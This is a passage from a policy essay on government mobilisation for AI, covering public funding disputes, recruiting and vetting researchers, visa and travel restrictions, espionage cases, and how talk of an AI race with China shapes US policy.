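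Some of the support for Genesis may also come at the expense of other research, though Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A mobilisation normally adds to total spending, but the administration's 2027 request would cut the Energy Department's Office of Science by 13 per cent, to $7.1 billion, while making AI one of its main priorities. Biological and environmental research would lose more than half its money, though the House committee restored most of that.

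### The argument over a backstop

A heated dispute about public money for AI concerned a guarantee that no government had granted. It began at a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was looking for support from banks, private equity and perhaps governments. Asked whether she meant a subsidy, she spoke of a backstop or guarantee, ITPro reports. Egypt Independent quotes her as saying it could "really drop the cost of the financing" and increase the loan-to-value, the share of a project that a company funds with debt (see the fourth row of the data centre table). AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) adds that she was worried about how long AI data centres would last, which makes them risky for lenders.

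Friar soon withdrew the idea, saying she had meant that the private sector and government both had to play their part in building industrial capacity (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). On 6 November Sam Altman wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". A few hours earlier David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had ruled out a federal bailout for AI, according to Tom's Hardware. The next day other officials said that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

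Altman's denial covered guarantees for OpenAI's data centres, but the company had asked for other help. In March 2025 it urged the White House to use tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure, and in October it asked for a wider version of a tax credit meant for chipmakers. Senator Warren's office (2026) cites both requests in a letter that accuses the company of wanting to keep its profits and pass its losses to the public. Unlike a guarantee, a tax credit costs the government money even when the investment succeeds, but it limits the government's loss when the investment fails.

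In October 2026 two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, drafted a resolution against bailouts. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* describes the draft, which *The American Prospect* had obtained. The draft compares AI borrowing to the mortgage lending that led to the 2008 financial crisis. It says that if an AI bubble bursts, Congress should refuse "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to failing companies and lenders, and help the people harmed instead. Casar wanted a vote early in the next Congress if Democrats won control, and they won it in November.

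The comparison with 2008 fits some companies better than others. The four largest spenders have paid for their data centres mainly out of earnings, so a fall in demand would hurt their shareholders first. Developers with no other business, and the firms that borrow to build for them, are more exposed. The draft also says that much of the lending takes place in private markets where little information is public. If so, neither the draft's sponsors nor their critics can know how far the losses would spread.

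Refusing to rescue AI companies would not destroy their data centres. In the example, a buyer pays $4 billion for the site and can use it more cheaply than the first owner could. That is a good argument against rescuing shareholders, but a less convincing one against any help for lenders, because a bank's failure can hurt people who never invested in AI. The draft does not distinguish between shareholders and lenders.

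But the resolution would not bind anyone. In a crisis, Congress could still vote for a rescue, and lenders may expect one from a government that has told them for years that the country must win at AI. They might then lend too cheaply even without a formal guarantee. A mobilisation would strengthen that expectation, since the government could hardly let the companies at the centre of its programme go bankrupt.

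### Where markets spend too little

The case for public money is stronger where companies have good reasons not to spend their own. Suppose that protecting a model's weights costs a developer $100 million and reduces expected losses from theft by $60 million for the developer and $500 million for everyone else. A company that cares only about profit will not pay, although the total benefit is more than five times the cost. A careful company might pay anyway, but it would have less to spend than its rivals.

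Safety research has a similar problem. If one developer finds and publishes a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions, every competitor can use it, so the developer pays the whole cost for a fraction of the benefit. Companies do fund safety research, partly because customers want models that behave predictably. But they have the least reason to fund work on dangers that would fall mainly on other people, or on ways for governments to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

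Taxpayers should not necessarily pay for all of this. The government could require every developer to protect its weights, and then the companies and their customers would bear the cost. A subsidy might replace money that a company would have spent anyway. This objection is strongest for locks, guards and secure software inside a company's own buildings.

The case for relying on private investment is weaker for things that no single company can supply. Outside researchers need computing power to test models independently, and government evaluators need salaries that can compete with industry's. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign spies that a company cannot buy, so the state's most useful contribution to security may be staff and information rather than money.

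These needs also cost far less than data centres. Five billion dollars, roughly what federal agencies have committed to Genesis, is about half of 1 per cent of the world's yearly AI spending. Adding it to that spending would speed up frontier training by perhaps a day or two. The same sum could pay for a lot of security and safety research, but only if enough qualified people were available to do it.

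## What mobilisation would change for researchers

Public money cannot quickly produce more people who know how to train a frontier model. A government that mobilised for AI would have to recruit the people who already know how, and most of them work for companies.

In a commercial race, companies attract researchers with pay, shares and interesting work, and anyone who gets a better offer can leave. In a mobilisation, the state recruits researchers by appealing to duty or by giving orders. It then limits where they travel, what they publish and which foreigners they talk to.

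### The Manhattan Project's scientists

Refugees from Europe did much to start the American atomic bomb programme. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian, helped write the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Enrico Fermi left Italy after its racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. Hans Bethe lost his university post in Germany because his mother was Jewish. He later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb.

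The Army distrusted some of these people. It denied Einstein a clearance in 1940, and Groves wanted to intern Szilard, but the secretary of war refused. Fermi was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942, the year he built the first reactor, and needed permission to travel. A strict rule against foreigners would have excluded Fermi, whose experiment the plutonium plant depended on.

Most of the senior scientists on the Manhattan Project joined because someone persuaded them. Groves had planned to commission those at Los Alamos as Army officers, but several physicists objected that military rank would get in the way of research, so they stayed civilians. The Army filled more junior posts by ordering drafted soldiers with technical training to the project.

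Groves relied on compartmentalisation, which meant telling each person only what their task required. Los Alamos was a partial exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that his scientists be free to discuss the whole problem with one another. In return they lived behind a fence, censors read their letters, and they needed permission for long journeys.

The physicist Richard Feynman later described how compartmentalisation could slow work. Soldiers at Los Alamos ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what they were for, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months, a rate nine times as high. They had also found better ways to organise the work, so secrecy probably explains only part of the difference, and the account is one man's recollection.

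Compartmentalisation could also be dangerous. Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium solutions without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. The Army let him explain the danger only after he said that Los Alamos could not otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety. An AI project run on the same principle might leave the people operating a model unaware of a danger that another team had found.

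Secrecy can reveal that a programme exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Frontier AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a halt in publishing for a government project would be less noticeable.

### What a citizenship rule would remove

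American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China, 37 per cent in the United States and 25 per cent elsewhere.

Where someone took their first degree is only a rough guide to where they were born. Conference authors also differ from the staff of frontier developers, who publish less. A citizens-only rule would exclude fewer than the 63 per cent who had studied abroad, because many have since become US citizens. A clearance rule could exclude more people, because clearances normally require citizenship and investigators also look at a person's relatives and money abroad.

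The government could also apply such rules selectively, a possibility that jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, raises in the blog post *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* Officials could require clearances for some AI work but exempt the companies they favoured, or renew visas faster for those companies' staff. Researchers would then have a reason to move to companies on better terms with the government.

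Excluding a foreign researcher can also help a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military during the Second World War. In 1950 officials accused him of communist ties and took away his security clearance. They kept him in the country for five years, then let him go to China, where he led its missile programme. One case does not show how often this happens, but it is a reason to count the rival's gains as well as the country's losses.

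### The $100,000 visa fee

Recent American policy has made it harder to hire skilled foreigners, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The H-1B visa lets employers bring in foreign professionals, with 65,000 places a year and another 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. Employers typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 in fees for each new visa. In September 2025 Trump added a one-time fee of $100,000 for new workers applying from abroad, arguing that companies were using the visa to replace Americans with cheaper labour. The fee has had a confusing history since then:

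- **December 2025.** A federal judge in Washington ruled that the president had the power to impose it.
- **June 2026.** A judge in Massachusetts struck it down as a tax that Congress had not authorised.
- **July 2026.** An appeals court refused to restore it while the government appealed, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026).
- **September 2026.** Trump extended it for a year, and a judge in California blocked the extension too.
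- **October 2026.** Officials began approving some applications without it, as an immigration law firm told Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee*.

The government has appealed, and the immigration agency intends to collect the fee again if the courts allow it, according to Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment*.

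Even if the fee returns, frontier developers could easily afford it. Over a three-year stay, it adds about 3 per cent to the cost of employing a researcher who earns $1 million a year, and a third to the cost of employing a university researcher on $100,000. The fee would therefore do more harm to the universities and small companies where many researchers start out. It does not apply to people already in the country on student visas, and very few employers have ever paid it, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Halts Trump Visa Restrictions as Appeals Court Rejects Bid to Reinstate*.

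In August 2026 the administration proposed a fee of $103,265 that could matter more to AI companies because it would also cover applicants already in the United States, including foreign students looking for their first job. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) also reports that a December 2025 rule replaced the random visa lottery with one weighted towards higher wages. This change could help highly paid AI researchers.

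The White House says the original fee reduced H-1B registrations from the largest IT outsourcing firms by 92 per cent. That may count as success if the aim is to protect American wages, but it is little evidence of how the fee affects frontier researchers. A government assembling a national AI project would probably want to exempt the people it needed.

### Private pay and public service

In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one young researcher about $250 million over four years. Oppenheimer earned about $10,000 a year at Los Alamos, or roughly $190,000 in today's money, so the offer was worth around 330 times as much per year. Such offers are rare, but pay varies widely even among good researchers. jhallard estimates that someone at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as someone at the 75th.

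In December 2025 the administration launched the US Tech Force, a programme to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Salaries are roughly $150,000 to $200,000, about what the government paid Oppenheimer after adjusting for inflation. Six months earlier the Army had made four technology executives, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta, part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve, and let them keep their company jobs. These programmes may help agencies buy and use AI sensibly, but they could not staff a frontier laboratory.

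A national project might not need to match private pay. OpenAI began as a non-profit and attracted leading researchers without offering them much chance of getting rich. But those researchers had chosen its mission, whereas a government that took over a company would be changing the mission its researchers had signed up for.

### China's limits on travel

The Chinese government has begun to restrict researchers without taking over the companies that employ them. In 2025 officials reportedly told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 some leading staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any foreign trip. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials chose people for their importance to the country and not just their seniority.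 China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, but applying them to private firms was unusual.

In September officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026). *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) cites a report that some DeepSeek staff also had to hand over their passports. Most of this information comes from anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people the limits cover.

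Separate, public exit rules took effect on 15 September. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, they let officials stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Prior reports that Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, sees the exit rules partly as a response to economic weakness and money leaving the country. So they need not be part of an AI mobilisation, although officials could use them in one.

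Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, is unsurprised by the travel limits, given American pay. He adds that China has done well at bringing researchers home in recent years, but "it now seems these might be one way journeys", as quoted in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*.

As Walsh's joke suggests, the main drawback of exit limits is that they could deter researchers from returning. Suppose that each year 50 leading researchers leave China and 60 return, a net gain of 10. A perfect exit ban would cut departures to zero, but if fear of being trapped also cut returns to fewer than 10, China would gain fewer researchers than before. Ambitious students might also leave before they became important enough to need permission. Neither effect would show up for several years, so the limits could look successful at first.

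### Can a government seize know-how?

Even if the law let the American government take over an AI company, it might not get what it wanted. jhallard argues that a frontier laboratory's most valuable asset is knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which experiments to trust and how to work out why a training run failed. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. There is no settled recipe for a frontier model, so developers rely on the judgement of a fairly small number of researchers.
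2. These researchers can leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already rich.
3. The state can take chips and weights and replace the chief executive, but it cannot make a researcher work 80 hours a week or have good ideas.
4. Under compulsion, people would work more slowly and cautiously. A few senior staff would resign, managers would have to reorganise their teams, and investors and customers would lose confidence.
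5. The government would then control a company that was no longer at the frontier.

How fast this happened would depend on how much the work slowed. jhallard put the American lead over China at about seven months in early 2026. If a seized developer with that lead worked at 80 per cent of its former speed while its Chinese rivals kept their pace, the lead would last 35 months (7 ÷ 0.2). At half speed it would last 14. A domestic competitor a month behind would catch up in five months at 80 per cent speed, or two months at half speed. A seized laboratory could therefore fall behind a domestic competitor long before the United States lost its lead over China.

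A dispute at OpenAI in November 2023 gives some support to the argument. The board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and it still controlled the company's models. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had not planned for this, and a government would presumably be better prepared, but the case shows that formal control can be of little use when most of the staff are willing to leave together.

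The OpenAI employees could have joined another American company. If the government merged every leading American developer, researchers would have no domestic competitor to join. They could still retire or teach, and they could move abroad unless the government restricted travel as China does. Many would probably stay because few other places have enough chips for frontier research, but the lack of alternatives would be less reliable at keeping them motivated than at keeping them in their jobs.

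Patriotism could do more to keep researchers on a state project. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. He left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Almost everyone else stayed, even after Germany surrendered. But they had volunteered during a world war, and many had fled the enemy. Many of the senior scientists returned to their universities within months of the war ending. An AI project without a war, or with many Chinese-born staff who did not see China as an enemy, could not count on the same loyalty.

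High pay would keep some researchers, but Meta's experience suggests that it does not always produce a good team. Meta persuaded researchers to leave OpenAI and Google DeepMind with packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but jhallard judged in early 2026 that the company had still not regained a place among the leading laboratories. The government would have difficulty getting Congress to approve such packages, though it could let a contractor pay them.

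jhallard also gives the most serious reply, which is that AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and every researcher they can do without weakens the staff's bargaining power. A laboratory that depends on 200 researchers could fall apart if they resigned, whereas one run by 15 executives and many AI systems would be much easier to control. A government might therefore do better to wait, although automation would also remove one of the few checks on what the government did with the laboratory.

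The objection also matters less if a government has a narrower purpose. If it wants to use one existing model for a few months, the weights may be enough. If it wants to stop a dangerous project, resignations may even help, unless the researchers start the same work somewhere else.

### Spies and vetting

The main reason to restrict researchers is the risk of espionage. In 2024 a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of passing AI trade secrets to Chinese companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft Of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade*. Wider evidence of weak security at AI laboratories also gives the government reason to look more closely at who works there.

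In a newer case, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since 2025, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recording device behind a television in a conference room used by executives. They charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI had found the device and reported it to the FBI. Quinn reports in *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters* that the company dismissed him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

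Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with spying for a foreign state, but they say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI initiative. They have said he may have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh and that a judge ordered him held without bail as a flight risk. His lawyers disputed that he was a flight risk, pointing to an interview for US citizenship scheduled for 6 November. Alfozan had not entered a plea when the judge made the order, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

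Jay Clayton, who leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States. Asianet Newsable notes that he did not call it state-sponsored.

Even if the allegations are true, they support individual vetting more than a ban on foreigners. A rule aimed at Chinese nationals would not have covered Alfozan, a Saudi engineer. A citizens-only rule would have excluded him in October, but perhaps not for much longer, since he was already applying for citizenship. Investigators who asked about his foreign contacts might have had more success, depending on when those contacts began. The Manhattan Project's spies included foreigners such as Klaus Fuchs, who was born in Germany, and citizens such as Theodore Hall, a young physicist born in New York who passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

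The costs of the two approaches can be compared with some invented numbers. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 are not citizens. Three of the non-citizens and one of the citizens are spies. Individual vetting catches half the spies but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of everyone else:

| | Spies removed | Loyal researchers removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizens-only rule** | 3 of 4 | 397 |
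| **Individual vetting** | 2 of 4 | About 50 |

The citizens-only rule excludes one more spy, but also about 350 additional loyal researchers. That could be worthwhile if a single spy could copy the weights of a superintelligent system. It does not seem worthwhile with today's models, especially if some of the excluded researchers went to work for a competitor abroad.

A developer could further reduce the number of researchers wrongly excluded by reserving the strictest vetting for people who can copy weights. If only 100 of the 1,000 had that access, a 5 per cent error rate would wrongly exclude about five. The other 900 could continue their research without access to the weights, though one of them could still hide a microphone in a meeting room.

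## How the language of race and war affects policy

Jay Clayton's remark about the alleged bugging of OpenAI presented AI as a race that the United States is leading. This description can affect policy even if it is inaccurate, because a government that believes it is in a race will spend, regulate and negotiate accordingly. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh drew attention to the risks of talking about an AI race as well as the risks of a race itself, according to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019).

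### How a description could come true

Some critics think that race talk can start the race it describes. Arbel and Tokson call it a possible "hyperstition", an idea that comes true because people act on it. In the usual security dilemma, one country's weapons alarm another. Here the trouble starts with words:

1. American leaders say that their country is racing China to dominate AI.
2. Chinese leaders take this as a sign of what the United States intends.
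3. They speed up their own AI development so as not to end up at America's mercy.
4. American leaders see China speeding up, conclude that they were right and go faster too.
5. The two countries are now in a race.

Each step needs its own evidence:

| Step | Evidence that would support it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders call AI a race** | Speeches, plans and articles | Plentiful |
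| **Rivals read this as intent** | Chinese officials' papers or statements that cite American language | One anecdote, and an experiment about trade |
| **Rivals speed up because of it** | New Chinese programmes that American actions do not explain better | Weak |
| **The first country responds** | American decisions that cite Chinese progress | Good, though much of the progress was commercial |
| **The race becomes real** | Both governments putting AGI first | Not so far |

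Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to her account in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Chinese participant told her meeting that the plan's talk of a race for dominance had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is one person's view, but it suggests that race talk could do harm even without an order from Xi Jinping, by weakening the people who argue for caution.

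*How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes* reports a survey experiment with 4,181 people in the United States and China. Accusations that the other country had broken its trade promises made people trust it less. The participants were members of the public reading about tariffs, so their responses are weak evidence of how the Politburo would react.

The third step is the weakest. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes a feedback loop in which Washington restricted chip exports, and Beijing then limited exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and announced its 2024 fund for the chip industry. But China was responding to the controls themselves, and would probably have responded in much the same way if President Biden had called them routine. The fund was also China's third such fund in a decade. Race language may still have mattered indirectly,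 if it helped Biden's officials win support for the controls.

American companies and officials have talked about an AI race with China since about 2017. Yet China's AI Plus policy of August 2025 mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, Transformer reports, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. If the American talk strongly affected Chinese policy, the effect should be easier to see after nine years. It may have a weaker effect, which a shortage of chips could be hiding. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and recommends that the United States avoid provoking it.

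Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race narrative largely a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him arguing that its stronger forms come almost entirely from the West and that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. He also warns that the narrative could become self-fulfilling. Both claims can be true, but evidence that China is not racing weakens the case that this has happened so far.

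### How often people call it a race

CSET, a Georgetown research centre, looked for competition language in more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from 2012 to 2019. The articles came from Reuters, the American military news site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. The researchers counted any language that described AI as a contest between two or more actors, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". They then sorted the uses by whether they were meant to explain the state of the world, motivate change or criticise the comparison.

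The number of articles using the language of race and war grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national AI plan. Most writers used this language to explain events. In the United States, the people who most often used it to motivate change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, they came from the French and Russian governments.

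This is useful evidence that people who are asking for something use race language, but it does not show whether they got what they asked for. The sample also ends three years before ChatGPT. It mixes commercial races with military ones, so the 2015 peak may have had little to do with China.

### What the companies wanted

Transformer's article draws on an unpublished 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, which traces how technology companies have used the race with China in lobbying. The main episodes include these:

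- **2017.** Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, the *New Yorker* reported. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.
- **2018.** After a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.
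- **2021.** A national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.
- **2024.** A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".
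- **2025.** OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan. It cited the competition in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.
- **2025.** OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that it thinks would help China to gain "global AI superiority".

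The companies' argument deserves suspicion because they kept making it while their requests changed, and because many of them stood to gain. But a self-interested warning can be accurate, and a policy that follows lobbying may have had other causes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, for example, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, a large increase but less than half of the fivefold one that Schmidt's commission wanted.

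To show influence, researchers would need officials' private records, or similar bills that differed mainly in whether lobbyists mentioned China. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported CSET and the research organisation RAND. Both appear to have shaped Biden's chip controls. The article includes its own funder among the influences, which counts in its favour.

### What experiments show

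An experiment could isolate the effect of race language by giving some people an article that calls AI development a race and others the same article in neutral words. No published experiment appears to have done this for AI.

The closest evidence on how the language of race and war affects policy comes from part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford University, describes the survey. Respondents were split into four groups, and all of them first read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. Three groups then read a further message. One message argued for staying ahead and quoted a leaked memo about China's "21st Century Manhattan Project". The other two described how a race could lead to catastrophe, one with a warning from Elon Musk about a third world war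 and the other with a more hopeful quotation from Stephen Hawking.

| Further message | People | Agree with more spending on military AI | Disagree | Agree with working hard to cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| **Stay ahead of China** | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| **War risks, with Musk** | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| **War risks, with Hawking** | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% |

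The Manhattan Project message did not increase support for military AI. Only the message with Musk had a statistically significant effect, and it lowered support. GovAI reports a 27 per cent drop, but this seems to be the drop in the average score on a scale from −2 to 2. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points.

Even that result is shaky. The message with Hawking described the same dangers in the same words and had no such effect. The researchers tested three messages on two questions, and with six independent comparisons there is about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one will look significant by luck. Groups of 500 are also too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about six points. And every group had read about an arms race, as the full wording in GovAI's *Appendix B* confirms, so the experiment measures the effect of adding alarm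 to race language and cannot isolate the effect of race language itself.

A poll by the campaign group America's New Majority Project found a bigger change, with support for policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rising from 19 to 33 per cent after people considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. But the pollsters asked the same people twice without a comparison group, and respondents may have guessed which answer the prompt was meant to encourage. Change Research found in April 2026 that most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. So pollsters can make the race argument look persuasive or unpersuasive by changing what they ask people to weigh against it.

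*Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2017) directly compares the two metaphors. Participants read about a "war" against climate change, a "race" against it or the "issue" of climate change. The Conversation's *Communicating climate change* gives the sample as 3,000 Americans. People who read about a "war" saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a "race", and responses to the neutral wording mostly fell in between. If the same held for AI, calling its development a war would cause more alarm than calling it a race. But nobody is competing against the climate for military power, so the result may not carry over to AI.

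### "Winning the Race"

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. It opens by claiming that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and adds that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres and more government use of AI, especially by the military.

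The race justifies some of these measures better than others. A country that needs computing power for its armed forces has a clear interest in building data centres quickly. It is much harder to see how removing references to misinformation and diversity from federal guidance on AI safety, another measure in the plan, would help the United States get ahead of China. When one goal is used to justify everything in a document, readers have to check each measure separately.

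Pete Hegseth has gone further than the plan by making the trade-off between speed and safety explicit. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that moving too slowly is a bigger risk for the military than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want. That may be right for software that sorts supply orders, but accepting imperfect alignment would be reckless in a system that chooses targets, and calling AI development a "race" does not distinguish between the two.

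### The campaign to stop state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). Supporters argued that companies could not compete with China while following different rules in every state. The head of one industry group called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand".

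In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republican leaders later tried and failed to add a similar measure to a must-pass bill (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). Trump then signed an executive order telling officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* presents this as a victory for the industry over both voters and the president's own party.

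The Senate vote on the moratorium is better evidence of influence than a list of lobbyists' speeches, because it shows what senators decided. Many senators accepted that the United States was competing with China, and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had warned that a country behind on AI would "fall behind everywhere". They still voted against the moratorium, so accepting the race did not commit them to the industry's conclusion. The language may have helped more with the president, who already agreed with much of it and needed fewer votes.

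Some of Trump's officials changed their minds about what competition with China meant for regulation. At first, officials cited it as a reason not to restrict frontier developers. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public, some of them began to favour a degree of regulation, and an executive order followed, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. China was still the rival, but there was now new evidence of danger.

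### Opposite policies in the same words

People have used the race with China to support almost every position on AI:

| Policy | How it is supposed to help America win | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer rules** | Companies can move faster | Senator Ted Cruz, OpenAI |
| **Tighter chip exports** | China falls further behind | Biden's officials, Anthropic |
| **Freer chip exports** | The world comes to depend on American technology | Nvidia, David Sacks |
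| **A state-led programme** | The government can fund AGI and protect it | The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Leopold Aschenbrenner |
| **More rules** | Well-chosen rules reduce risks without costing the lead | Carnegie Endowment |

China has regulated AI since 2021, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that China's experience shows a country can regulate and still compete. This position is unusual because it uses China's record against the case for deregulation.

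These groups disagree partly because they define winning differently. Biden's senior officials increasingly worried about who would reach AGI first, so it made sense to deny China chips. Sacks thought America would win if the world ran on its technology, which is a reason to sell more chips. Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". How officials define winning is a better predictor of policy than how often they say "race".

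The language of race and war still limits which policies people can defend. They can argue for strict regulation or none, and for free trade in chips or a ban, as long as they promise that America will stay ahead. They have very little room to argue for accepting a smaller lead in exchange for more safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments all endorse responsible AI but delay or weaken any rule that might slow their own companies. The European Union's AI law and China's rules show that governments do not always make this sacrifice, though they do face pressure to. Based on the race model, hostile language could also make each side more willing to take risks.

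### If the rivalry is real anyway

People who use race language can reply that avoiding it would not end the rivalry. Kannegieter describes AI in China as primarily a state-led initiative, part of national planning since 2017. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) calls the contest the defining technological rivalry of a generation and compares its urgency to that of the nuclear and space races. On this view, Beijing pays attention to chips, budgets and export controls, and gentler metaphors from American politicians would not make it trust the United States more.

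Public opinion offers some support for this. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that people who knew more about AI thought American leadership mattered more, but were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that the worry comes from broader attitudes towards China. If so, politicians who talk about an AI race are drawing on an existing distrust of China.

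Warnings about China can also be useful. Werner, who wants less race talk, concedes that companies would have good reason to raise the alarm if China were fully committed to AI and Washington were lagging. She did not think this was the case in 2024, when she estimated that China was about a year behind. She also observes that competition with China is nearly the only argument that reliably persuades both parties in Congress to fund something, even climate policy. A politician who thinks the electricity grid needs rebuilding may therefore mention China simply to get the work funded.

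That is an understandable tactic, but it can leave people with false beliefs. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* found that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, while 12 per cent thought the United States was and a third were not sure. The poll of 3,488 adults does not show where they got this idea, and GovAI found a milder version of it in 2018. But most experts put the United States ahead, so the public may be making a mistake like the belief in a missile gap. Voters who think their country is losing may support risks they would otherwise reject.

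A warning is more useful when it names a particular danger and a remedy. Others can check the claim in "Foreign spies may steal model weights, so developers should protect them," and the remedy threatens no one. "America must dominate AI" leaves unclear how much dominance would be enough, and foreign governments have good reason to see it as hostile. The rivalry may well be real, but that supports specific warnings much more than calls for dominance.

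### Other comparisons

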